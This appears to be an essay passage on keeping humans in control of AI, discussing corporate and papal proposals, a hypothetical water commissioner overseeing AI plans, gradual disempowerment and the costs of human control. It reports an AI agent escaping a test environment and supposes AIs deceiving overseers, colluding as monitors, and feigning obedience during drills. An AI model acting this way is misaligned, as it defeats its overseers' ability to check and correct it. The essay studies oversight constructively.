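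The preference disappears in other settings. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Of those given the choice, 78% picked the AI. The AI interviews also led to 12% more job offers, although human recruiters made every hiring decision.

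Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, so people who do a job may overestimate how much others want a human to do it. A preference for human work will probably last longest where customers are paying for the relationship, as with a priest, a nanny or a favourite singer. That preference could support many jobs, but it gives workers no influence over an AI's decisions about water, medicine or war.

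### What companies and the Pope have asked for

Several prominent calls for people to keep that influence came in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

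Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct would put human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's September report *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's models, and writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

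In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that the whole industry limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

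The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that had none. But until somebody sets and enforces a number, OpenAI can decide what counts as enough. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

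Pope Leo XIV focused more on law and responsibility when he addressed AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October. He said that machines are instruments, not persons, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026). He opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, and wanted their developers to be clearly responsible for what they do. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* adds that he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought the most urgent need was international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice.

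Microsoft's approach relies on obedient models, while the Pope's relies on people being accountable for the results. Altman and Brockman doubt that obedience would be enough. They write that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

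### Approving a plan that nobody can check

Suppose the AI's plan for the town's water network is 60,000 pages long, and the law requires the water commissioner to approve it. She can't check it, and neither can anyone she could hire. If she signs, the AI has in effect made the decision, but people will blame her if the plan fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

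Refusing plans because she feels uneasy would not help. Suppose 95% of the AI's plans save the town $10 million each, the other 5% cost it $100 million each, and she can't tell which are which. If she approves everything, the town gains an average of $4.5 million per proposed plan. If she refuses half of them at random, she blocks good and bad plans in the same proportion, and the average gain falls to $2.25 million.

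She can do much better without understanding any more hydraulics. She could try each plan in a tenth of the town first. Suppose the delay costs $1 million, and a bad plan does a tenth of its damage before the trial exposes it. Or she could ask a rival company's AI to look for faults, and refuse any plan it objects to. Suppose it objects to 60% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones.

| The commissioner's rule | Average gain per plan |
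|---|---|
| Approve every plan | $4.5 million |
| Refuse half of the plans at random | $2.25 million |
| Refuse when the rival AI objects | $7.0 million |
| Approve a full plan only after a trial | $8.0 million |

Both rules can fail. The trial is worth running only if it exposes at least 22% of the bad plans, and some faults, such as slow corrosion, might take twenty years to appear. She would do better to ignore the rival AI's objections if it shared so many blind spots with the planner that it caught fewer than about one in ten bad plans. The two AIs could also collude, so she would want the rival to come from a company that gains when the rival finds a fault. She could also test the rival now and then with a plan containing a deliberate fault.

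She can also refuse because she dislikes what the plan would do. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that imagines people successfully governing superintelligence, defends this kind of authority. Its main character, Alice, runs a company whose research she can't follow. An AI assistant prepares explanations overnight of how the company's work will affect people and which decisions are hers. The essay compares her to a consumer, who doesn't know how to make a product but can often recognise when it doesn't work.

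It also describes a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in transparent ink. The clients dictate a method they don't understand instead of saying what they want to achieve. The commissioner would make the same mistake if she insisted on a particular kind of valve. If she instead rejects the plan because the park must stay open, the AI can look for another, and her refusal has changed the result even if the original plan had no technical flaw.

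This works only if the AI reports the effects honestly. The essay acknowledges the same problem for another character, Charlie, who questions AIs and gives them feedback. He couldn't catch a superintelligence that intended to deceive him, so the system relies on other AIs to do so. The essay also assumes that people have already solved the main technical and political problems, so it describes a goal but gives no evidence that anyone can reach it.

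Refusing the plan could be useful even if the commissioner could not tell whether it was good. A refusal would keep the old network running while others looked for problems, make the dispute public, and show whether the AI still obeys when refused. The commissioner could occasionally refuse a harmless plan as a drill, although an AI that recognised the drill might obey then and resist later.

But the commissioner can only really refuse a plan if the town can live with the result. If the old pipes are about to burst, or if nobody but the AI can operate the pumps, she has to sign whatever it proposes. To keep her authority real, the town therefore has to pay for spare capacity, people who can run the network by hand, and at least one other source of plans. Towns may stop paying for these things after a few years without trouble. The essay raises a similar concern about Alice, who could stop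 trying for a long time before anyone noticed the harm.

### Competitors who drop the human step

Even an official with real power to refuse slows decisions down, and rivals might do without one. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, develops this worry and describes how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people's interests.

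Competition speeds this up. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and governments fear that restraining their AI will let less cautious rivals get ahead. Losses of human influence also reinforce one another. Firms that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to lobby for weaker rules, and a state that gets most of its revenue from AI has less to fear from a general strike. People could keep every formal right in the table at the start of this section but find that those rights matter less and less.

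OpenAI's own account supports part of this argument. In September one of its AI agents got out of a restricted test environment, and the company paused work on its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry don't agree that this is good but "share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged the audience to reject that view.

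Competition won't necessarily remove humans from every kind of decision, because some human steps cause much more delay than others. If the town council takes a week to approve a ten-year plan, it adds about 0.2% to the schedule, but the network can't run if someone has to approve every adjustment to every pump. Elections and decisions about goals are rare enough that dropping them would save a competitor very little time. The pressure to remove humans is much stronger in financial trading, warfare and AI research, where being slightly faster than a rival can decide the outcome.

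Narayanan draws a similar distinction for AI research. He thinks people don't have to be involved in every task, as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. He calls the remaining human bottleneck essential for staying in control. In his view, regulators should focus on fully closed loops, in which AI improves AI without people, rather than on computing power or superintelligence as such. Such a rule would let companies automate most of the work, so they would have less reason to evade it, but they could still satisfy it with a person who approves everything.

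Laws can also remove the advantage of dropping the human step by binding all competitors. For example, limits on truck drivers' hours mean that no haulage company can legally win business by making its drivers work through the night. Kulveit and co-authors suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, taxing AI revenue and measuring how much influence people still have. They don't claim that these measures would be enough, and they call for research on how to keep a whole society, rather than a single AI, serving people.

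The hardest case is competition between countries, because no government stands above them to enforce a limit. Leo XIV addresses this problem by calling for international institutions, and OpenAI by calling for shared standards, but neither explains how to make a reluctant country comply. Citizens can demand such rules most effectively while companies and governments still need their work and taxes.

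### The victims of human control

Keeping people in decisions they make worse also harms people. Driving is an early example. Researchers at Waymo reported in 2025 that the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. The figure comes from the company, and such crashes are rare enough that the true reduction is uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, more people would be injured if the law required a human to drive every car.

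The same could be true in a hospital where doctors may overrule a more accurate AI, or in a court where a tired judge sends an innocent person to prison. These victims are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which patients the AI would have saved, whereas the people killed by an AI's mistake can be identified.

This objection is much stronger against some human roles than others. A patient who insists on a human surgeon puts only herself at extra risk. A hospital that requires human surgeons for everyone imposes that risk on patients who might have preferred the machine. The commissioner is in the hospital's position because other people drink the water, so she needs a better reason to refuse than her own discomfort.

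Voters impose risks on other people too. If a town votes down safer pipes to save a park, children who had no vote may drink worse water. Defenders of the vote can reply that the town can reverse a bad decision at the next election, whereas people who hand over the power to decide may never get it back. That is a serious reason to accept some avoidable harm, but it is a much stronger reason to keep human control over goals, laws and the AI's powers than to keep a human driver in every car.
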